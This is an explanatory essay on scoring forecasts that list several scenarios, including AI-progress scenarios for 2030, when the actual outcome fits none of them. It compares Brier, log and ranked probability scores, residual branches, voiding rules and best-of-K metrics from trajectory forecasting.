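# Scoring scenario-set forecasts when the future matches none of the branches

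## Scenario sets, scores and the four ways to miss every branch

A forecast is a statement about the future that someone can later compare with what happened. The simplest kind gives the probability of a single event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and can be scored with well-tested methods. Other forecasts, called scenario sets, describe a handful of possible futures, often giving each a name and a page of narrative, and sometimes a probability. Governments and research groups publish them on many subjects, including artificial intelligence (AI). Scenario sets are harder to score, and hardest when what happens resembles none of the futures described.

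Suppose that in 2025 two forecasters assign probabilities to three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow future, AI systems are capable assistants that help people with their work without replacing them. In the moderate future, they are effective collaborators. In the rapid future, they match or surpass the best humans in most domains. Forecaster A divides all the probability among these three futures, while Forecaster B reserves some for "none of these".

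| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | not offered |
| Forecaster B | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The three futures are shortened from those that *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presented to a panel of AI experts.

A *scenario set* is a forecast that describes several futures, called *branches*, with or without probabilities. B's "none of these" is a *residual branch*, an explicit option with its own probability. It makes B's list a *partition*, a list of outcomes of which exactly one must happen. A's list is a partition only if no fourth kind of 2030 is possible. By making three probabilities add up to 1, A has in effect ruled out a fourth kind, perhaps without meaning to. Some forecasters give a *band*, a range instead of a single number, for values ("AI will manage tasks of 2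 to 6 hours") or probabilities ("a 60 to 80% chance"). *Resolution* is deciding, after the fact, which outcome occurred.

Published scenario sets are often not partitions. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off", and gives no likelihoods. It adds that they are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will contain elements of each. The forecasting platform Metaculus, by contrast, requires the probabilities on a multiple-choice question to sum to 100% and scores each forecaster on the option that turns out to be true.

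The difference reflects two separate traditions. Planners use scenarios to test how a policy would hold up in different worlds, so a scenario can be useful to them without being likely. Scoring began with weather forecasts. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), the meteorologist Glenn Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a score that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest. Political scientists later used such scores on experts' predictions, and tournaments followed. In one, run by a US intelligence research agency, the top 2% of entrants became known as "superforecasters". A few projects now combine the traditions. For example, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote four scenarios for 2030 and then asked workshop participants for probabilities on related questions.

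### The Brier score and the log score

Two scores do most of the work in this field. In the form used here, lower is better for both.

The Brier score is the sum of the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened, where the branch that occurred counts as 1 and every other branch as 0:

Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability on branch i, and yᵢ is 1 or 0. If 2030 is a clear case of moderate progress, A's score is 0.30² + (0.45 − 1)² + 0.25² = 0.09 + 0.3025 + 0.0625 = 0.455. B's score, summed over its four options, is 0.565. A perfect forecast scores 0, and certainty in the wrong branch scores 2. For yes-or-no questions, many people use only the single term (p − y)², which, as *The theory of proper scoring rules* in the guide to the scoringrules software package points out, gives half the score that the full sum gives. Brier scores from two publications are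 therefore comparable only if both used the same version.

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

Log score = −ln(p of the branch that occurred)

With moderate progress, A scores −ln 0.45 = 0.80 and B scores −ln 0.35 = 1.05.

B does worse on both, even though the two forecasters hardly disagree about the relative probabilities of the three described futures. If we set aside B's residual branch and rescale the rest to sum to 1, B's probabilities become 0.31, 0.44 and 0.25, almost exactly A's. Nearly all of the gap in their scores comes from the 0.20 that B assigned to the residual branch, and B can make up that loss only if none of the three futures occurs.

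The log score depends only on the probability given to the branch that occurred, while the Brier score also depends on how the forecaster spread the remainder. A third forecaster who gave 0.45 to moderate and 0.55 to rapid would match A's log score of 0.80 but have a higher Brier score, 0.605, because all the remaining probability is on one branch. The log score also penalizes confident errors much more heavily. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains about 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. An outcome given zero probability produces an infinitely bad log score, which is one reason Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

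A single score on one question is weak evidence of skill. B may be the better forecaster and still score worse in 2030. Evaluators usually average scores over many questions, and the averages are directly comparable only when both forecasters answered the same ones. A scenario set about AI in 2030 resolves once, so this kind of evidence accumulates slowly.

### What makes a score proper

The obvious scoring rule, which neither formula uses, rewards people for exaggerating. It sets your score equal to the probability you gave to the truth, with higher being better. A forecaster who said 80% gets 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it does not.

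Metaculus shows this with a die. You believe, correctly, that the chance of rolling a six is 1 in 6, or about 17%. Under the obvious rule, where higher is better, your expected score is 0.72 if you say 17%, 0.80 if you say 5%, and 0.83 if you say 0%. Under the log score, where lower is better, the honest answer of 17% has an expected score of 0.45, which beats 0.54 for 5%.

The same thing happens with scenario sets. Suppose A believes the stated probabilities. Under the obvious rule, A's expected score for reporting them is 0.30² + 0.45² + 0.25² = 0.355. If A instead announces that moderate progress is certain, the expected score rises to 0.45. The expected score is an average of the reported probabilities, weighted by A's beliefs, so A maximizes it by putting all the probability on the branch A thinks most likely. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction,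 and Estimation*, call this rule the linear score and reject it "despite its intuitive appeal".

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. It is *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. If S(p, q) is the expected score of a forecaster who believes q and reports p, and lower scores are better, then a proper rule satisfies S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for every p. A strictly proper rule allows equality only when p = q.

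For the Brier score the proof takes one line of algebra. The expected score of a forecaster who believes q and reports p is

1 − 2Σ qᵢpᵢ + Σ pᵢ² = (1 − Σ qᵢ²) + Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The first bracket depends only on the beliefs, so the forecaster cannot change it. The last term is the squared distance between report and belief, which is zero for an honest report and positive for any other. For A, an honest report has an expected score of 0.645, while pretending to be certain of moderate progress has an expected score of 1.10. The log score has the same property with a different measure of distance, and under it the expected penalty for pretending to be certain is infinite.

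Some scoring rules are proper but not strictly proper. People often grade a scenario set informally by asking which branch came closest and whether the forecaster had rated it the most likely. Gneiting and Raftery call this the zero-one score. It gives A no reason to lie about which branch is the favorite, but A gets the same score whether A gives that branch a probability of 0.45 or 0.90.

These proofs all average over the listed outcomes and assume that exactly one of them happens. When the actual outcome is not on the list, or nobody can say whether it is, the formulas can't be applied until someone decides how to treat it.

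### Four kinds of miss

An outcome can fail to match any branch for four different reasons, and a remedy that works for one can be useless for another.

The outcome may lie beyond the outermost branch. Someone waiting for a train allows for three cases (on time, ten minutes late, twenty minutes late) and the train comes two hours late. What happened is clear, but the list stopped too soon. In the AI example, systems in 2030 would have gone far past the rapid description or fallen short of the slow one. The remedy is to leave the ends of the list open, so that the last branch reads "twenty minutes late or more". Metaculus does this with many numerical questions. One asked for the highest rate of core US inflation in 2021, on a scale that ended at 6.5%, and was resolved as "above 6.5". The drawback is that an open branch does not distinguish a near miss from a huge one.

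AI progress can quickly reach the edge of a forecast range. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The median answers of experts, superforecasters and the public all fell between 3 and 4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was within the expected range, but more than seven months of the year remained.

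A second kind of miss is a mixture of branches. A couple expects either to move to the coast and work from home, or to stay in the city and keep going to the office. They move to the coast and commute. AI in 2030 might surpass every living mathematician and still be unable to tidy a kitchen, which would fit the rapid branch in one respect and the slow branch in another. Mixtures are hard to avoid because people build scenario sets from only some of the possible combinations of features. For its first AI scenarios, developed in 2023, the Government Office for Science took five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which makes 32 combinations. Its analysts removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The other eight had no branch of their own, even though they had passed the plausibility check. Making the branches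 at either end open-ended doesn't help with mixtures. Scoring a mixture requires separate questions about each feature, or some measure of how close the outcome came to each branch.

A *conditional forecast* says what will happen if a stated premise holds, but sometimes the premise fails. Suppose a driver says, "If we take the motorway, we'll be there by six." An accident closes the motorway, so the family takes the back roads and arrives at eight. The late arrival does not show that the forecast was wrong. Metaculus handles such cases by *voiding* the question, which means dropping it from the score. In its example, one forecast applies if it rains today and another applies if it does not. If it rains, Metaculus annuls the forecast for a dry day and scores only the other.

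The premise of a scenario set is often easy to overlook. The Government Office for Science leaves any policy intervention by the UK government out of its five scenarios so that officials can test policies against them. If the government then acts, as the scenarios are supposed to help it do, a premise of all five has failed. Forecasters can address this by writing the premise down beforehand and giving it its own probability, so that the score still penalises those who expected the wrong conditions. If they state the premise only after the forecast has gone wrong, they can use it to excuse almost any error.

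Finally, the wording may be too vague to say which branch occurred. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for less than $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as a "restaurant" or as selling something "regularly", and an arbiter had to decide. Specialists make the same mistake. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in school classrooms from their analysis, after extensive vetting, because forecasters had read it in opposing ways. A residual branch doesn't help, because nobody can say whether the outcome belongs in it either. It does help to define the terms in advance, or to name in advance the person or panel who will decide.

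A real outcome can miss the branches in several of these ways at once. For example, governments might restrict the sale of advanced chips in 2028, and by 2030 AI might be superb at mathematics and poor at physical work. A might say that the forecast assumed an open chip market and ask for the question to be voided. B might say that this is plainly "none of these" and claim the 0.20. A third person might call it moderate progress overall. Each reading gives a different score, so the forecasters need to agree on a rule for choosing between them before they know which reading would favor them.

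## Scoring an outcome that was not on the list

Suppose everyone agrees in 2030 that AI matches none of the three descriptions. B gave this outcome a probability of 0.20, and A in effect gave it 0. If we treat that 0 as A's actual forecast, we can score both forecasts over the same four options.

| What happens | A, Brier | B, Brier | A, log | B, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.455 | 0.565 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
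| None of these | 1.355 | 0.865 | infinite | 1.61 |

On the Brier score, B does 0.49 better than A when the surprise happens, 0.11 worse if progress is moderate, and 0.01 worse if it is slow or rapid. When one of the listed futures occurs, B does 0.055 worse on average, using A's own probabilities as weights, so over many similar forecasts one surprise would offset about nine ordinary results. B scores better on average if "none of these" happens more than about 10% of the time. It would still do so if the true rate were 11% instead of the 20% it forecast, because 0.11 is closer to 0.20 than to 0.

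The log score has no such break-even point. One surprise makes A's average infinitely bad, however well A did on everything else.

### Is an infinite penalty right?

There is a serious argument for an infinite penalty when a forecaster gives zero probability to the outcome that occurs. Forecasters are supposed to revise their probabilities as evidence arrives, using Bayes' rule, which multiplies each probability by a factor that reflects the evidence. A probability of zero therefore stays at zero. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, observes that giving zero to the true outcome is an error that no later evidence can correct, and that this is in an important sense infinitely bad. Pruss does not recommend that everyone adopt such a penalty.

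A strictly proper scoring rule can give an infinite penalty when the outcome was not on the list, but it doesn't have to. *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) defines a log score for forecasts that each come with their own list of outcomes, gives an infinite score to anything off the list, and proves that the rule is strictly proper. But the Brier score is also strictly proper, and its worst possible value is 2. Pruss shows that a rule like the Brier score stays strictly proper if you add a penalty of any size for outcomes given a probability of exactly zero. Forecasters who honestly report a zero expect no extra penalty, and the penalty further discourages everyone else from reporting a false zero.

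The size of the penalty has to depend on what the forecast is for. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to people who care about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. An engineer designing a dam cares about that difference. It is much less clear that anyone forecasting AI five years ahead can tell a 1% chance of "none of these" from a 0.01% chance.

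There are also two reasons to score scenario sets leniently. First, A never explicitly gave other outcomes a probability of zero, because the form only had boxes for three scenarios. Second, judges will sometimes be wrong when they decide that none of the scenarios happened. If 2% of yes-no questions end up with the wrong answer on record, someone who is certain that the true answer is no should report a 2% chance of yes, because that is the chance that the record will show a yes. Under the log score, a single mistaken resolution against a forecast of zero outweighs any number of good forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) uses a model of such errors to argue for keeping probabilities away from 0 and 1 before taking the log score.

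Many people who use the log score set a minimum probability, like the 0.1% at Metaculus. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses one in a million. The choice of minimum partly determines whether A or B scores better. If the evaluator replaces A's zero with 1%, A's log score in a surprise is 4.61, and B scores better on average if surprises happen more than about 7% of the time. With a minimum of 0.1%, that break-even rate falls to 4%, and with one in a million it is below 2%.

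A minimum probability can also make a score improper, depending on how the evaluator applies it. Properness is defined relative to a set of permitted forecasts, so if the rules forbid anything below 1%, forecasters whose beliefs lie within the permitted range still do best by reporting them. The score may stop being proper if forecasters can enter any number and the evaluator raises the probability of what happened to 1% only when calculating the score. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses scores as rewards for training an AI forecaster, proves that this version of the log score is not proper. Its counterexample has two outcomes, one less likely than the minimum. That outcome will be scored at the minimum even if the forecaster reports zero, so the forecaster does best to report zero and move the spare probability to the other outcome.

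Forecasters can also gain by reporting zero when their probability is somewhat above the minimum. Suppose the minimum is 1% and a forecaster believes that "none of these" has a 2% chance. If only two outcomes are possible, an honest report has an expected score of 0.098, while a report of zero has an expected score of 0.092, and lower is better. In general, reporting zero improves the expected score of anyone who gives the residual branch less than about 2.7 times the minimum. The log score is supposed to make people think about exactly these small probabilities. As Ye and colleagues point out, the Brier score needs no minimum, which seems to me a considerable advantage for a scenario set with a residual branch.

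### Voiding the question

A more lenient response is to void the question when nobody's list contains what happened. To keep the comparison fair when the question still counts, the evaluator removes B's residual branch and rescales the rest to 0.3125, 0.4375 and 0.25, the near-copy of A's forecast described earlier. If progress is moderate, B's Brier score is then 0.477 and A's is 0.455.

The main thing A and B disagreed about was the chance of a surprise, and this procedure never scores it. A third forecaster could give 0.99 to "none of these", divide the last 0.01 among the three futures in B's proportions, and get exactly B's scores. The algebra shows why. Write q₀ for the forecaster's belief in the residual branch, and q̃ and p̃ for the beliefs and the report after rescaling. The expected score is then

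(1 − q₀) × S(p̃, q̃)

This expression does not include the reported probability of the residual branch. An honest report is still as good as any other, so the rule is proper, but not strictly proper. Voiding makes sense when the forecast was conditional from the start, like the one about arriving by six if the motorway is open, but B's forecast was unconditional.

It is worse to void the question without rescaling. Suppose B's probabilities stay at 0.25, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.20, and a surprise counts as zero for everyone. Under the log score, B's expected score is now

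−Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ, summed over the three listed branches only

Probability on the residual branch can no longer earn anything, and it leaves less for the other three. Moving it to them lowers the expected score, so the best report puts zero on "none of these". What remains is ordinary log scoring, for which the best report is pᵢ = qᵢ/(1 − q₀). The Brier score leads to the same place. Its expected value is

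(1 − q₀) × [1 − Σ q̃ᵢ² + Σ (pᵢ − q̃ᵢ)² + p₀²]

and the last two terms vanish only if p₀ = 0 and every other pᵢ equals q̃ᵢ. By B's own beliefs, hiding the 0.20 improves the expected log score from 1.04 to 0.86 and the expected Brier score from 0.562 to 0.519. Replacing the zero with some other fixed payment wouldn't help, because B would receive it whatever the report was.

| Treatment of a surprise | B's Brier score if moderate | B's best report for "none of these" |
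|---|---|---|
| Score it as a fourth option | 0.565 | 0.20 |
| Void it and rescale | 0.477 | anything below 1 |
| Void it without rescaling | 0.565 | 0 |

### The forecaster's dilemma

These results are special cases of a theorem that Gneiting and Ranjan proved in 2011. If a proper score is multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome, forecasters get the best expected score by multiplying their probabilities by the weights and rescaling them to sum to 1 before reporting them. Voiding without rescaling gives surprises a weight of zero, so forecasters score best by giving them a probability of zero.

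The opposite selection is just as harmful. People often look back at forecasts only after something dramatic has happened, which gives dramatic outcomes a weight of one and everything else a weight of zero. The best strategy is then to always predict drama. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) names the problem and cites the praise for economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and only then asks whether anyone predicted it. A forecaster who exaggerates the chance of a shortage every day is not penalized on the days when there isn't one.

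Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases to see how badly scoring only extreme outcomes can mislead. One forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance about each case. Another always gave the long-run distribution. A third, the "extremist", copied the first but shifted every forecast upward by a large fixed amount. Their average log scores over all cases were 1.22, 1.42 and 5.90, where lower is better. Over only the highest 5% of outcomes, the scores were 2.30, 3.03 and 1.88, so the extremist scored best.

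The effect depends on how predictable the subject is. When the best forecaster could foresee most of the variation, selecting cases by their outcome did not change the ranking. AI is unlikely to be that predictable several years ahead. If journalists returned to scenario sets only when every branch had failed, a forecaster who put 0.90 on "none of these" every time would appear to be excellent.

Statisticians have two main ways to focus on some outcomes without creating this incentive. A *conditional score* rescales the forecast within the region of interest and ignores the rest, which is the same as voiding and rescaling. A *censored score* leaves the region unchanged and merges everything outside it into a single outcome with its own probability. Under the log version, the forecaster gets −ln pᵢ if listed branch i occurs and −ln(1 − Σpᵢ) if none does. This is the same as the log score on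 B's four options, because the merged outcome is a residual branch.

de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, prove that censoring works for strictly proper scores in general. A forecaster gets the best expected score only by matching the true probability of every outcome in the region, and so also the total probability outside it. Conditioning loses that total. They also show that, when two forecasts disagree about the region, a test based on the censored log score has the best possible chance of detecting which one is right. The conditional version lacks this guarantee.

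Evaluators who want to study surprises can also group cases by forecast instead of by outcome, an approach Lerch and colleagues consider safe. For example, an evaluator could collect fifty scenario sets in which B gave the residual branch a probability of 0.20 and count how many ended in that branch. If B is well calibrated, the count should be about ten.

### Comparing forecasters with different lists

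So far A and B have listed the same three futures. In practice, two organizations rarely divide the future the same way, and the division affects the score.

Suppose A splits the moderate future into one where AI collaborates mainly on software and one where it also collaborates on laboratory work, with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.20. If the software version happens, the split worsens A's log score from 0.80 to 1.39 and A's Brier score from 0.455 to 0.755, although neither A's beliefs nor the world has changed. If progress turns out to be slow instead, the split leaves A's log score at 1.20 but improves the Brier score from 0.755 to 0.655, because the squares of 0.25 and 0.20 add up to less than the square of 0.45.

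Adjusting for the number of branches does not solve this. Metaculus's Baseline score is a rescaled log score that gives 0 for equal probabilities on all options and 100 for a perfect forecast. A forecaster who gives 0.35 to the correct option scores about 4 if there were three options and about 24 if there were four. This is a reasonable way to measure improvement on blind guessing, but it means that adding a "none of these" option that nobody thinks likely raises everyone's score.

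To compare two forecasters, an evaluator has to translate both forecasts into a common partition, usually by merging branches until the lists agree. For example, a forecaster C might distinguish only between AI that matches the best humans in most domains, at 0.30, and AI that does not, at 0.70. A's forecast translates into 0.25 and 0.75. B's "none of these" branch could include futures of both kinds, so B has to say how its 0.20 divides between them, preferably before 2030.

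Merging has a drawback too, since it can reverse a ranking. De Punder and colleagues describe a vase with one silver ball, two orange ones and three blue ones, from which a player draws a single ball. Jim believes the numbers are one, four and one, and Pam believes they are two, one and three. Pam has the better expected log score over all three colors. But only the silver ball wins a prize, and if we merge orange and blue into "not silver", Jim's forecast of a one in six chance of silver is exactly right, while Pam's one in three is too high. Both rankings are valid answers to different questions, so the evaluator should choose the partition before knowing which forecaster it favors.

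A residual branch can also change meaning while a forecast is open. Some events on the prediction market Polymarket have named outcomes, reserved slots for outcomes that may emerge later, and an "Other". According to Polymarket's *Negative Risk Markets*, "Other" narrows each time a new outcome gets a slot, and the company advises people not to trade it directly. If a forecaster had 20% on "Other" in March and 12% in June, they may have changed their mind, or they may hold the same opinion after a candidate they considered 8% likely moved from "Other" to its own slot. Anyone scoring a residual branch over time needs a record of which outcomes were listed on each date.

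### Expecting a surprise without knowing what it is

Course slides credited to Jacob Steinhardt include a forecast of which basketball player would score the most points per game in one week of October 2021. The forecast gave five stars between 12% and 19% each and left 23% for "Other". Neither the top scorer, Ja Morant, nor the runner-up was among the five. The slides call the forecast "pretty bad". Yet its Brier score was 0.715, which is better (lower) than the 0.795 it would have received if Giannis Antetokounmpo, the player it favored most, had been the top scorer.

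Nothing has gone wrong with the arithmetic. A residual branch measures whether someone expected the list to fail, and here the forecaster did. It gives no credit for knowing how the list would fail. Someone who had written "Morant, 5%" and left 18% for the others would get the same score once the evaluator merged both into "Other". The log score can separate the two kinds of knowledge, because

−ln p(Morant) = −ln p(Other) − ln p(Morant, given Other)

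Everyone can compete on the first term. Only people who described their surprises in advance can compete on the second.

A forecaster can also score well on the first term easily by making the listed branches very narrow. A scenario that names a president, a company and a date for each breakthrough will almost certainly not happen as written. A forecaster who lists five such scenarios and assigns 97% to the residual will usually get an excellent score while telling the reader very little. Scores on a residual branch are therefore informative only when compared with other people's scores on the same list.

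Decision theorists have studied what people should believe when a possibility they had never considered comes to light. The best-known proposal is *reverse Bayesianism*, which Karni and Vierø introduced in 2013. On learning of a new possibility, you make room for it but keep the relative probabilities of the old ones. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states the condition as

π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F)

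where E and F are events you already knew about, π₀ is your belief before the discovery and π₁ your belief after it.

Suppose that in 2027 someone describes a future in which AI systems are superb researchers but governments forbid their use outside a few laboratories. A and B both give it a 12% chance. A has to shrink the original three branches, which end up at 0.264, 0.396 and 0.22. B can take the 0.12 out of the residual branch, leaving 0.08 there and the other numbers unchanged. Both updates follow the rule. Later work by Karni and Vierø covers people like B, who know there are possibilities they haven't thought of. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) cites that work as an extension of the original theory.

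Reverse Bayesianism does not by itself justify voiding and rescaling, although both preserve the ratios among the listed branches. It is a rule for revising beliefs after the discovery. It does not determine how much probability to reserve beforehand, which is what A and B disagreed about and what people tend to underestimate. An evaluator also cannot infer what A would have said in 2025 from A's later beliefs because, as *Unforeseen Evidence* points out, beliefs after a surprise reflect ordinary learning as well as the new possibility. For example, the news that governments are considering a ban might introduce A to a new future and also make the rapid one seem less likely.

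Unforeseen possibilities also weaken a standard argument for making the listed probabilities add up to 1. The argument is that anyone whose probabilities don't add up to 1 will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities For Modelling Unforeseen Events* (2013) replies that a rational person may refuse to bet either on an event or on its opposite, because they worry about what the bet would lead to if something unforeseen happened. The paper suggests valuing a decision in an unforeseen situation as you would in the most similar foreseen one. In effect, this gives each listed event some extra probability to cover the unlisted events similar to it.

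A could use that idea. If AI in 2030 has gone far past the rapid description, A might say that the 0.25 on "rapid" was always meant to cover such outcomes, and that people who prepared for "rapid" were better prepared than most. The scores in this section can't give A credit for this, because they don't depend on how close an unlisted outcome is to one of the branches.

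## Giving credit for coming close

A score can give A that credit only if someone first says how far apart the branches are. The simplest way is to put them in order. Then, if 2030 brings slow progress, the score can penalize probability on "moderate" less than probability on "rapid" without anyone measuring the distances.

### Branches in order

In *Scoring in Context*, the philosopher Douven explains the idea with an example in which three colleagues predict whether a student will get a high, middle or low grade. The student gets a low one.

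| | High | Middle | Low | Brier score | Log score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.185 |
| Emma | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.305 |
| Frank | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.225 |

All three gave the true grade the same probability, so their log scores are equal. Frank has the best Brier score because he spread the remaining probability evenly. But David seems to have come closest, since he put most of his remaining probability on a grade next to the true one, and only the *ranked probability score* (RPS) ranks him first.

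The RPS turns an ordered list into a series of yes-or-no questions. Here they are "Is the grade high?" and "Is it high or middle?" The score is the average squared gap between the forecaster's probability of a yes and the answer:

RPS = Σ (Pₖ − Yₖ)² / (n − 1)

There are n branches, and k runs from 1 to n − 1. Pₖ is the total probability on the first k branches, and Yₖ is 1 if the outcome is among them and 0 if not. David's score is (0.1² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.185. Forecaster A would score 0.076 if progress is moderate, 0.276 if it is slow and 0.326 if it is rapid. The RPS is strictly proper because each term is a Brier score for one yes-or-no question, so an honest report gives the best expected score on every term and therefore on the total.

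A more obvious method is to keep the Brier score and multiply each term by the distance between that branch and the truth. Douven proves that every rule of this kind is improper. Under one set of weights, David believes 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 but would expect to score best by reporting 0.146, 0.548 and 0.306. If he adopted those numbers as his beliefs and repeated the exercise, he would end up at 0.083, 0.833 and 0.083. Emma and Frank would end up at the same numbers, so the weights alone determine the final answer. Douven still thinks an improper rule can be acceptable for grading people who don't know how they will be graded.

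A weakness of the RPS is that it treats all neighboring branches as equally far apart. If someone adds a grade between middle and low, and David gives it no probability, his score worsens from 0.185 to 0.243. To avoid this, the evaluator has to give every branch a position on a scale.

### Branches on a scale

Suppose that in the three branches, AI can complete software tasks that take a human expert 4, 16 and 64 hours, respectively. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, which goes up by one with each doubling, the branches are at 2, 4 and 6.

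The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) extends the RPS to numbers. It asks the yes-or-no question "Is the outcome at or below x?" at every point x on the scale and adds up the squared gaps:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below x, y is the actual outcome, and the 1{...} term is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, also give a second form, which is easier to calculate by hand:

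CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The score is the average distance between a draw and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws. Lower scores are better, and the score is in the same units as the scale.

If AI can complete 8-hour tasks, the outcome is 3. A's average distance from it is 0.30 × 1 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. Half the average distance between two draws from A's forecast is 0.795, so A scores 0.705. If AI can complete 256-hour tasks, the outcome is 8, the average distance is 4.1 and A scores 3.305. Each further doubling of task length adds exactly 1 to the score. Unlike an open-ended top branch, the CRPS therefore distinguishes near misses from huge ones, and it is finite for every finite outcome.

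The second term of the formula keeps the score proper. Without it, A would expect a score of 1.59 from an honest report and 1.10 from pretending to be certain of moderate progress. Including the term lowers the honest report's expected score to 0.795 and leaves the other at 1.10.

Giving credit for closeness is a stricter test than a residual branch, because forecaster B has to say where on the scale its 0.20 on "none of these" belongs. If the outcome is 256 hours and B put the whole 0.20 there, B scores 2.125 and easily beats A. If B instead expected AI to stall at 1-hour tasks and put the 0.20 there, B scores 3.765 for the same outcome and loses to A, despite having predicted a surprise.

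### Counting only the nearest branch

It is simpler to ignore the probabilities and measure the distance to the nearest branch.

| Outcome | Distance to nearest branch | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1 | 0.705 |
| 256 hours | 2 | 3.305 |
| 256 hours, after A adds a branch there with probability 0.001 | 0 | 3.298 |

The extra branch makes A's forecast look perfect on one measure but barely changes its score on the other. (The last figure assumes that A shrinks the other three probabilities in proportion.) Grading by the nearest branch therefore rewards forecasters for listing as many branches as the rules allow.

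Engineers who build self-driving cars have a lot of experience with this problem. Their models use a few seconds of traffic data to predict several paths, usually six, that a car or pedestrian might take, each with a confidence score. Such a forecast is a small scenario set, except that it resolves within seconds and researchers can test the models on thousands of cases.

*Argoverse* (2019), a public dataset for this task, uses best-of-K error, the distance between the true endpoint and the closest of K predicted endpoints. The paper notes that a model with five good paths gets the same error as a model with one good path and four bad ones. To check the other paths, it proposes counting how many of the predicted paths stay on the drivable area.

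A second common measure, the *miss rate*, is the share of cases in which no guess comes close enough. In *Argoverse 2* (2023), close enough means within 2 metres. One baseline model there missed 84% of the time with one guess and 42% with six, and its average endpoint error fell from 7.71 to 2.90 metres. Some of that gain comes just from having more attempts. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced a rival dataset from the company Waymo, found that best-of-K error "artificially improves" as the number of guesses rises. It proposed mean average precision, which penalizes confident guesses that miss. By that measure, results were best with three guesses for forecasts 3 or 5 seconds ahead and with six for forecasts 8 seconds ahead.

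Other variants use probability more directly. The main ranking metric in *Argoverse 2* adds a Brier-style penalty, which *Bootstrap Motion Forecasting With Self-Consistent Constraints* (2022) defines as (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the closest path. *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (2021) reports a version that adds −log p instead. With the Brier-style penalty, adding the long-shot branch at 256 hours still improves A's score there, from 2 + 0.75² = 2.56 to 0 + 0.999² = 1.00. With the logarithmic penalty, adding the branch worsens the score from 3.39 to 6.91.

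Another flaw of the Brier-style version is that it is improper with more than two branches, because it keeps only one term of the full Brier score. If A's probabilities of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25 are honest estimates of which branch will be nearest, A gets the best expected score by reporting 0.302, 0.535 and 0.163 instead.

Weighting each path's error by its confidence also fails, because the best strategy is then to collapse all the paths into a single central one, according to *Shifts* (2021), a dataset for testing models in unfamiliar conditions. Dropping the second term of the CRPS creates the same incentive.

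Best-of-K error also distorts forecasts when a model draws its guesses at random from a probability distribution. Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, prove that, with many guesses, the distribution that minimizes this error is approximately the square root of the true one, rescaled to sum to 1. Spreading guesses out helps because a guess in an empty region may prevent a large error, while another guess where there are already many reduces the error only slightly. They checked this with 50,000 outcomes from a standard bell curve and 256 guesses at a time, and the lowest error came from the square root, which is a bell curve about 1.4 times as wide as the true one.

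*Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) describes how teams have tailored their forecasts to such metrics over years of competition. Best-of-K error rewards a cluster of guesses around the most likely path, because one of them may land almost exactly on the endpoint. Measures based on a window around the endpoint give no credit for a second guess inside the same window, so they reward spreading guesses out. Some teams have trained separate models for separate metrics. Others generate 64 candidate paths and delete those that lie close together, in some cases matching the deletion distance to the size of Waymo's window.

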